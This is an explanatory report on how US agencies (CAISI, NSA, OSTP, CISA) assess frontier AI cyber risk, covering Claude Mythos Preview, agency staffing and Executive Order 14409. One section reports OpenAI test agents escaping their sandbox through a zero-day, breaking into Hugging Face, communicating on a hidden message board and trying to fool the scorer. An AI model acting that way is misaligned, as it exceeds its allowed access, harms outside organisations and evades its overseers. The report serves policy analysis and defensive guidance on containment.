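# How the US government assesses the cyber risk of frontier AI: OSTP, the NSA, CAISI and what they disclose

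## What AI cyber risk is and why the US government began to test for it

AI cyber risk is the chance that an AI model helps someone break into computer systems and do harm there, or breaks into them without being asked to. Several US agencies now try to assess this risk for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Their work uses a few terms from computer security.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the stages of an intrusion

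A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker make it do something its owner didn't intend, such as crash, leak private files or hand over control of the machine. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to do this. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. A researcher can often prove that a flaw exists by crashing the program. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a proof of concept does not show that an attacker could use the flaw to do harm. Most tests of AI models before the spring of 2026 went no further than a proof of concept.

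Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the software's developer does not yet know about it. Once the developer publishes a repair, called a patch, attackers can go after every machine whose owner has not installed it. Hospitals and utilities often install patches too late because they cannot easily take their systems offline. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The figures come from a tracker of 3,529 flaws with known exploits, so they leave out the many flaws that are never exploited.

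An exploit is usually only one part of an attack. Defenders describe an intrusion as a series of stages called the "kill chain". Attackers first study the target (reconnaissance) and prepare their tools. They then get in through an exploit, a stolen password or a phishing message that tricks an employee. Once inside, they try to gain administrator access, then move from machine to machine (lateral movement) until they reach the data or systems they want to steal, encrypt or destroy.

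AI models now help at all of these stages, though unevenly. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI can let attackers scout targets, find vulnerabilities and trick people in fewer steps and less time. Defenders gain less speed, because installing patches and checking alerts takes coordination between teams. Phishing has become cheap. *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, cites an academic study which estimated that AI could cut the cost by more than 95%. Attackers who are already inside an unfamiliar network also use AI to understand it and choose which machine to attack next, according to Microsoft's analysts, as summarised in VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack*.

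Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts from a year of misuse for *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats*. Of these accounts, 67.3% had used AI for preparation such as writing malware, and only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. But the harder uses are growing. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. These figures are one company's assessment of its own users. The rise in risk ratings is also partly another measure of the same shift in what attackers were doing, because Anthropic's risk score gives the most weight to activities such as lateral movement.

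GAO's technology assessment *AI and Cybersecurity*, released on 20 November 2026, describes one case in which attackers used AI to prepare for attacks. In June 2026, investigators found that attackers had built a malware laboratory that used AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agents searched security research for new attack techniques, tested malicious code against different security products and reported which versions got past them.

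### Capability and risk

Suppose a model can turn a known flaw in hospital software into a working exploit. That capability is the same whoever uses the model. Safeguards are the training, filters and access limits meant to stop the model from helping with attacks. With safeguards on, the model refuses an attacker who asks for the exploit, unless the attacker finds a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. But the model may also refuse the hospital's own security engineer, who wants the exploit to learn which machines are exposed. With safeguards off, both get the exploit. The engineer can then patch the exposed machines, but the attacker can break into any that the engineer has not reached.

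A test score measures only a model's capability. To judge the risk, an assessor also has to know which safeguards will be in place, who will have access and how well the likely targets are defended.

The last of these can matter more than the model. In GAO's other example, from February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker got into devices with credentials stolen in past incidents, which worked because the devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). Nothing in GAO's account required a zero-day, or obviously required a frontier model. An agency that watched only for advanced exploit-writing would probably have missed the campaign. GAO drew both cases from industry reporting, so they illustrate the threat but don't show how common it is.

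### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under a restricted release, also called Project Glasswing, Anthropic provided the model for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before models with similar skills became widely available.

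Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser in which Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit by morning. The company had not trained the model specifically for these skills. They came from general improvements in coding and reasoning that also made it better at patching flaws, which suggests that a developer cannot easily build the defensive skills without the offensive ones.

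Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some of them, which would let it prove later that it had already held them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI found that a later version completed it in 6 of 10. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether it could attack a well-defended system.

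Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. According to a June account by the research group Epoch AI, some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. The absence of a catastrophe is evidence about risk when safeguards and defenders are in place, but it is little evidence of what the model can do.

Anthropic has since added partners to Glasswing, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October 2026 the company moved the members into a broader programme with three tiers of access for security professionals. Restricting access gains time, but the National Academies doubt that such controls can last when the technology spreads so quickly.

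### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the second event of 2026, an AI system rather than a human attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had told law enforcement and did not know which model was responsible.

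Five days later, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents were its own, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing both models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit-writing. To measure their maximum capability, it had made them less likely to refuse and turned off the filters it uses in its products. The test environment was meant to block internet access, but the agents found a zero-day in the software that supplied them with code packages and used it to get online. They then targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of material about the test.

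According to a timeline OpenAI later published, the agents first got out on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July. An earlier warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity from a run of the same benchmark, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

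OpenAI also let an outside evaluation group, METR, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another, had been communicating on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first described the models as trying to obtain the test's solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they call often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text. I would still give METR's account of the motive more weight than OpenAI's preliminary one, because it rests on about 1,300 records of what the agents did and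 reasoned.

The incident was also a real case of the problem in the hospital example. Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions with commercial frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code and the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an intruder. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own machines. The defenders had therefore faced full safeguards, while the attacking models had run with reduced ones. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

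The case shows a problem for anyone who tests models, including government laboratories. To measure a model's full capability, testers have to turn its safeguards off, and a capable model with its safeguards off is a hazard to their own network and to other people's. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident, as Revell reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

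### The federal bodies and the steps of an assessment

Seven federal bodies have a part in what follows.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known as the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is the model-testing unit of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and its AI Security Center handles AI security.
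- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House science office, whose director, Michael Kratsios, is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), under Sean Cairncross, is the White House office for cyber policy.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure.
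- The Treasury Department, which has the financial system to worry about, sought access to Mythos Preview in April 2026.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department's export-control office.

The government's first response to Mythos Preview was disorderly. According to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, Cairncross led it, and Anthropic briefed CISA and NIST. CISA would normally have worked out what such a model meant for water systems and power companies, but the administration had spent the previous year cutting its staff and budget. The nominee to run the agency had also waited more than a year for Senate confirmation. The administration was in court with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk, and for that reason several people Axios approached would not discuss the model.

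Most of what officials knew about Mythos Preview came from the company that made it. IAPS argued that the government needed to be able to check such claims itself, and recommended funding for CAISI and joint evaluations with CISA, the NSA and the Energy Department. GAO and the National Academies both found no widely accepted way to evaluate what AI can do in cyber operations. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified cyber benchmarking and voluntary access to models before release. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended later that month.

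An assessment of a model, whichever agency runs it, goes through seven steps:

1. The agency finds staff who can run a hacking test and interpret the result.
2. Someone with the authority to decide takes responsibility for the decision, and that person may work in a different agency from the testers.
3. The testers get access to the model, preferably before its release and in a version without safeguards as well as the one the public will use.
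4. They test what the model can do, for example by having it write exploits or work through a simulated network.
5. Officials turn the scores into a judgement of risk, which means weighing the safeguards, the likely users and the state of the targets' defences.
6. They take action on that judgement, or decide that none is necessary.
7. They settle the disclosure: what to tell the developer, other agencies, Congress and the public.

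## What technical capacity CAISI, the NSA and OSTP have

Besides skilled testers, an agency needs equipment, information and a budget. Its technical capacity comes down to five things that an outsider can ask about:

- People who can build a test, run it and notice when it has gone wrong. A model that fools the automatic scorer, for instance, gets a high score for a skill it may not have.
- Computing power to run many copies of a model for hours or days. OpenAI's test that led to the Hugging Face break-in involved roughly 1,200 agents.
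- Secure facilities, which means test machines from which a model cannot reach the internet, and separate rooms and networks for classified material.
- Knowledge of real attacks and real targets. Testers who don't know what foreign hackers can already do cannot tell how much a model adds.
- Money to pay for the rest, every year.

Staffing is the least publicly documented part of these agencies' capacity, and funding is the best documented. CAISI's budget is known, but its headcount is unpublished. Neither figure is public for the NSA's AI Security Center, and only CISA has public figures for both.

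### CAISI

CAISI started as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Some of its early leaders came from AI research. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI, as head of AI safety under the first director, Elizabeth Kelly. In February 2025, news outlets reported that NIST planned to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), the reported plans included significant reductions at the institute. There is no public figure for how many people it lost.

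Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. Its mandate from the Commerce Department includes checking foreign models for backdoors and working with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, OSTP and the intelligence agencies. The name changed again in autumn 2026. The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) attributes this to a 29 September directive that made federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and the NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. Most of the documents relevant to an assessment still use the older names.

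CAISI's budget has hardly changed in three years. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank Center for a New American Security, traces the funding in an appendix. Congress allowed up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 and then extended the same level through 2025. A federal technology fund promised another $10 million in July 2024, but agencies usually have to repay such grants within five years. By November 2025 NIST had received almost 60 percent of that money and paid back 20 percent. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

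For comparison, Egan and her co-authors proposed $59.2 million a year for CAISI, which would pay for 100 people, $5 million of computing, and $20 million of contracts, grants, events and travel. They estimate that one employee costs about $342,000 a year, including a salary of $190,000, which is close to the most that the standard federal pay scale allows. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 29 people if CAISI spent nothing on computers. This is only a rough guide to CAISI's size, since it also works with guest researchers and borrowed staff. Cyber is just one of its subjects, and even the enlarged CAISI in the proposal would have only ten cyber experts, though some of its 20 general evaluation scientists would presumably work on hacking tests too.

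Some members of Congress want to spend more on CAISI. Days after the Hugging Face break-in became public, FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million. Obernolte withdrew it because no one could yet know what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported it.

It is easier to find out what CAISI's staff do than how many there are. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six small teams in Washington and San Francisco. The Cyber team runs automated and human-assisted tests of whether models can find vulnerabilities, develop exploits and automate other parts of an attack. The Frontier Assessment team builds the infrastructure for large, fast evaluations and works with developers to test models before release. The Agent Security team works on jailbreaks and on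 attacks that hijack AI agents. The other three teams cover chemistry and biology, the use of AI in real settings, and partnerships. As of 30 September 2026, none was hiring, although one accepts outside researchers through a National Academies programme. In late 2025, by contrast, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited a wide range of AI experts to join through federal hiring, guest research and other routes.

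CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns and removed him within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic, with which it was in court. The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and held a defence post at OSTP (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November. Arvind Raman, who became NIST's director only on 30 June, runs both NIST and CAISI.

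Directors do not run tests, so this turnover is weaker evidence of lost capacity than it would be if evaluators had left. But the Burns case hurts recruitment. Most people who know frontier models well have worked for one of a few companies, and CAISI will find it harder to hire them if a past job at the wrong company can end an appointment.

CAISI has published no figure for its computing power. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations. CAISI needs a partner with the right networks and clearances if a test uses a secret exploit or compares a model with what a foreign intelligence service can do.

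The main formal channel to such partners is the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the AI Safety Institute set up and chaired from November 2024. Its founding members included the NSA, the Pentagon's AI office, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. Through the taskforce, CAISI's evaluators can ask specialists whether a task in a test resembles a real operation, or whether an exploit a model wrote would work against equipment that utilities use. The member agencies have not published how much staff time they contribute. An assessor told that a test had interagency support should ask which agencies took part and whether their experts helped design it or only received the results.

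### The NSA

The NSA announced its AI Security Center in September 2023, two months before the AI Safety Institute existed. The center is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence contractors, technology companies and other agencies to protect military suppliers and new technologies. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 survey by Horizon, an organisation that places experts in government, reports that the center works with CAISI on evaluations. The center also advises on how to run leading commercial models on the most highly classified systems. The June 2026 national security memorandum, NSPM-11, added work with willing companies, such as joint exercises in attacking AI systems and help with vetting staff and securing data centres.

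The NSA's largest advantage comes from its work outside this unit. The agency breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence, and it watches foreign hackers try to do the same to the United States. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, and is responsible for the security of classified and military networks. If a new model writes a working exploit for a common type of office router, CAISI's testers can record how often the model succeeds and how much help it needs. NSA analysts may also know whether attackers already have such an exploit. The model adds little to the threat if a foreign service has had a better exploit for two years, but much more if criminal groups have been trying to build one and failing.

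Civilian agencies have no comparable source of this knowledge, and the NSA can share it only with people who hold clearances. The NSA also has classified networks where testers can use real attack tools without exposing them. This is probably the best technical argument for giving the agency a central role in testing. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director determines which models count as covered frontier models.

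The NSA's ability to test AI models is much harder to establish. The agency has some of the government's best hackers, but it publishes no headcount or budget for its AI Security Center, so outsiders don't know how many of them test AI models. Experts in network intrusion also have to learn how to get the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it suitable tools and enough time. A tester without that skill may set a model up badly and wrongly report that it cannot do something. CAISI's staff use this skill all the time, which may be one reason the two agencies cooperate.

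### OSTP and ONCD

OSTP is a policy office that coordinates agencies, advises the president and reviews other bodies' work. It has no laboratory and runs no tests of its own. Under the executive order, its director, Michael Kratsios, is consulted on or reviews much of the work, including the classified benchmark. Under NSPM-11, he also helps lead a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power to run advanced AI. The number of OSTP staff who work on AI is not public, nor is the number of them who could evaluate a technical test report.

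OSTP's staff can still learn a good deal by using released models, attending company briefings, reading CAISI's reports and questioning the people who wrote them. If the testers share their full results, staff can check a summary against them. But they cannot reproduce a score or find out for themselves whether the testers drew out a model's full capabilities. They depend on CAISI or the developer for that, and on the NSA and the other intelligence agencies for information about what foreign hackers can do.

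On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story by The Information about a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the head of ONCD. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

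Officials who have overseen evaluations could help OSTP ask better questions about the results. Reuters does not name the three officials, so it is unclear whether they are evaluators or managers. The plan would not increase the government's total staff, and it takes up the time of senior CAISI staff while the center has no permanent director. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others expect closer ties to the White House to raise CAISI's profile and perhaps its funding. Both could happen, because an office with more influence over CAISI would also have more reason to fund it.

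OSTP can also consult outside experts. The president has asked the Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. Its members include Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI models run on, and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Both men know the industry well but have a large financial interest in what the government concludes.

ONCD has a wide mandate and, according to Horizon, a few dozen staff. It reportedly drafted much of the executive order, and agencies must consult it at almost every step. Some of its AI specialists left in the weeks before the Horizon survey. Like OSTP, it can coordinate an assessment but must rely on others for measurements.

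### CISA and the Energy Department's laboratories

CISA knows more than the other bodies about civilian targets. It coordinates security advice for 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, including water, energy and hospitals. If a model can exploit an industrial controller, CISA is the agency most likely to know who uses that controller and how long a repair would take. In 2024 it also held two tabletop exercises for AI incidents, the first with the NSA, the FBI, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, and used the results to write a guide to sharing information about AI security.

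CISA now has far fewer people to do this. CyberScoop reported in June 2026 that the agency had lost more than 1,000 of the roughly 3,400 employees it had at the end of the Biden administration. The same month, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin testified that it needed about 2,800. Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* presents that target as a further reduction, but it puts the current workforce at about 2,200, so reaching the target would mean hiring about 600 people. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, told Congress that Mullin had not yet formally requested them.

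Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) describes a fiscal 2026 spending agreement that gives CISA $2.6 billion, about $300 million less than before, but sets aside $20 million to fill critical positions. For 2027, the administration has proposed cutting more than $700 million. By June, CISA had its third acting director. Nick Andersen held the post in August, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. That month, Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to examine how the staffing losses had affected the agency's work.

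These figures don't show how many of the people who left understood AI. Even CISA's reduced budget is 260 times CAISI's, but CISA's staff must divide their attention between assessments of new models and ordinary intrusions. The government has also lost the Cyber Safety Review Board, which studied major attacks after they happened. The board had completed three investigations, including one of a Chinese break-in at Microsoft, when the administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Homeland Security's deputy secretary said then that the department would eventually rebuild it.

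Unlike CAISI, the Energy Department has plenty of equipment but only a loosely defined role in cyber assessments. Its 17 national laboratories have a large scientific workforce and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design nuclear weapons and have classified facilities, and the department's machines were the first to host frontier models in a classified setting. The executive order gives the department no task, but NSPM-11 calls for it to provide high-security computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national security uses. Kratsios suggested in mid-2025 that the department could evaluate chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI. The laboratories are therefore a natural place for large secret tests, though the number of their cyber specialists free to run them is not public.

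The executive order gives the Treasury Department a leading role, but the department is new to this work. It knows how banks are exposed and has an office for the financial sector's cybersecurity. Horizon found little public information on which Treasury offices would do the AI work or how many people they have.

### The October 2026 guidance on test environments

On 16 October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and CISA published joint advice on how to test a dangerous model without letting it escape. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and broken into real organisations or websites. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It applies to a "control incident", in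 which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the agencies' advice the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing test environments. The agencies want testers to place controls at every layer, from the model and the software that gives it tools to the host machine and the wider network, so that one failure does not let the model out of the test environment. They tell testers to search for hidden channels through which agents could leave notes or cooperate, as the agents in the OpenAI test did on their message board. They also warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, had told Congress earlier that month that this had become normal in the industry because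 there is too much data for people to read. The agencies also recommend that executives take part in decisions to stop or restart a test and that independent auditors check the controls.

The guidance is good evidence that the three agencies have people who understand how AI agents get out of test environments and can agree on a common text. It is weaker evidence that the agencies can test such agents themselves. They wrote it three months after the Hugging Face incident, when the main failures were already public, and based parts of it on NIST's existing cybersecurity standards. It would be better to check whether the government's own test environments meet the ten practices, since CAISI and the NSA also run capable models with reduced safeguards.

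### Hiring programmes

The administration has two main remedies for the shortage of staff. Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in 2025, brings technologists into government for limited periods, and the executive order directs OPM to hire more cybersecurity staff through it. NSPM-11 adds an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of outside AI experts whom the government vets in advance and can call on. A reserve would suit this work because the demand for testers jumps when a new model arrives, and vetting someone for secret work can take months.

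It is unclear whether Tech Force or the reserve has produced any evaluators. OPM has not released the number of people either programme has placed at CAISI, the NSA's AI Security Center or OSTP. CAISI had no openings at the end of September, which is not encouraging, although people on temporary tours may join without an advertised post. The most useful figure would be the number of people who have started work on AI evaluations since June, which an aide could request from OPM.

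Groups outside government have proposed remedies too. Horizon started its own fellowship to place AI and security experts in federal offices quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work, and proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new research center. Private organisations run such centers under government contract, so the centers can pay more than the civil service. Horizon and the Federation both want more experts in government, which may bias their accounts of the shortage, but CAISI's budget and CISA's losses support those accounts.

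### Whether the government can see new capabilities coming

In May 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview, Bailey argued in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* that the government lacks the systems, relationships and technical capacity to anticipate frontier capabilities, so every such model would be a surprise. But by that month CAISI had, by its own count, completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models. That is more than one a month since the AI Safety Institute opened, on a budget of about $10 million a year.

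The two claims are compatible because evaluators test models that already exist and that they have access to, while anticipating a capability requires predicting what the next model will do. Even a well-staffed agency might have failed to anticipate Mythos Preview's hacking skill, which was a by-product of general improvements. Testers can at least follow the trend by giving each new model the same tasks, and the Frontier Assessment team's job includes assessing how capabilities may develop. Forty evaluations are useful for this if CAISI kept the tasks comparable and added harder ones as models improved.

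The count does not show how good or deep the evaluations were, or how many dealt with hacking. NIST has published assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face's responders used. Anyone can download these two, so outside experts can repeat the tests and judge CAISI's methods. They can do this for few of the American models that CAISI tested before release. CAISI issued the joint guidance in October and is now taking comments on a draft about measuring how much AI improves people's performance at a task. The Associated Press therefore somewhat overstated the case when it wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

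Bailey also attributes the surprise partly to the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, because a company with that designation cannot easily show officials what it is building. Better testers would not have solved this problem. I think Bailey is right that the government had little foresight and too few people, but it did have a small group who could measure a model's hacking skill. Their work depended on access to models and on the NSA's knowledge of real attacks.

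As of early December 2026, the main strengths and gaps of each body are these:

| Body | Strength | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026; a dedicated cyber team; working relations with developers | About $10 million a year; no permanent director; no open positions in September; leads only unclassified tests; headcount and computing power not public |
| NSA | Knowledge of real attacks and foreign hackers; classified networks; highly skilled cyber staff | Size, budget and AI testing record of its AI Security Center not public; can share much of its knowledge only with cleared people |
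| OSTP | Access to the president; can bring agencies together and question their results | Runs no tests; depends on others for scores and intelligence; size of AI staff not public |
| ONCD | Coordinates cyber policy; reportedly drafted much of the executive order | A few dozen staff; recent loss of AI specialists; no public sign of testing of its own |
| CISA | Knowledge of civilian networks and critical infrastructure | Lost about a third of its staff; a series of acting directors; further cuts proposed |
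| Energy Department laboratories | Supercomputers, classified facilities and a large scientific workforce | No task under the executive order; number of cyber specialists free for AI tests not public |

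## Who decides which models are dangerous

A June 2026 order by President Trump gives the NSA's director the power to determine that an AI model's hacking ability has passed a secret threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". No US official is responsible for declaring a model dangerous, and this power is the nearest equivalent. The director's determination covers only the model's capability, and the order does not specify who judges the risk.

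The power to decide which models are dangerous comes from Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3(a) is two sentences long, with an introductory clause that lists the officials involved. An agency's influence over an assessment depends largely on where in the section it appears.

### Section 3(a) of the executive order

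The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold. They also have to maintain the process, since a difficult test may become easy within months as models improve. The NSA and CISA formally act for their parent departments, Defense (which the order calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security.

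While they do this, they must consult the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, through Sean Cairncross, the head of ONCD. They must also consult Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, in his other post as the president's science assistant, and the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, but CAISI is part of NIST, so its evaluators can take part through the NIST director.

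The order does not define consultation. In ordinary government usage, officials who must consult someone have to ask for that person's view but may then disregard it. Knowing that Commerce "was consulted" on the benchmark is therefore much less useful than knowing whether CAISI's staff saw the test tasks and whether the three agencies changed anything in response to the staff's comments.

The second sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult Cairncross, Kratsios, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials. It drops Commerce from the group, along with Treasury, which helps to develop the benchmark. The director can still ask CAISI for its results, but a determination made without them would comply with the order.

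The order also doesn't set out a way to resolve disagreements. If Kratsios and CISA's director both think the NSA has misread a test, they can tell the NSA's director, but to go further they would have to take the matter to the Defense Secretary or the president. A developer has even less recourse, because the order sets out no appeal and its closing provisions rule out any right that a company could enforce in court.

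### What "such a determination" covers

It isn't clear whether the NSA's director determines the threshold for covered models or whether a particular model is covered. The preceding sentence directs the three agencies to "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered, and "such a determination" could refer to either the threshold or the designation.

Most readers seem to assume the second reading, in which Treasury, the NSA and CISA set the threshold together and the NSA's director alone decides which models have crossed it. Horizon, for example, describes the director as deciding whether to designate each model, with the benchmark as evidence. The list of people to consult fits this reading because it seems meant for repeated decisions. The next paragraph of the order fits too, since it lets developers ask the government to "determine" whether a model under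 development is covered.

The grammar arguably favours the first reading, since the threshold is the only thing the earlier sentence tells anyone to determine. The NSA's director would then set the threshold, but the order would not specify who applies it to a given model. The paragraph about developers' requests assigns that job only to "the Federal Government", so CAISI or the three agencies together could in principle do it. But this reading is also odd, because the order would first tell three agencies to set the threshold and then give the decision to one of them.

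The difference matters to anyone trying to hold an official responsible. Suppose the government decides in December that a new model is not covered, and criminals use it in January to break into hospitals. If the NSA's director designates models, the director made the mistake or at least signed off on it. If the director only sets the threshold, the mistake could lie with whoever ran the test or compared the model's score with the threshold, and the order doesn't identify that person. The drafters probably intended the usual reading, in which the director decides model by model. An aide could settle the question by asking the NSA how many determinations its director has signed. If there is only one, it probably sets the threshold.

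### No licence, and no veto over release

A designation mainly brings a model under the voluntary framework and does not ban it. Under the framework, a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and the government and the developer can choose those partners together. The order also treats covered models as useful tools, and CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them where appropriate.

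Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. A developer can release its model even if it disagrees with the NSA or never asked for a test.

The clause limits only what officials may read into Section 3, so the government keeps its powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its control over exports to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models. Commerce has only an advisory role in the benchmark, but it holds a binding power that the NSA's director lacks.

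The government can also influence developers through informal pressure. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critical analysis by a legal policy institute, argues that developers could in theory override the government's concerns but know they might face legal and financial retaliation. It cites the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation unconstitutional, but a company planning a release still has reason to treat an NSA objection as more than advice.

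### NSPM-11 and the government's own AI systems

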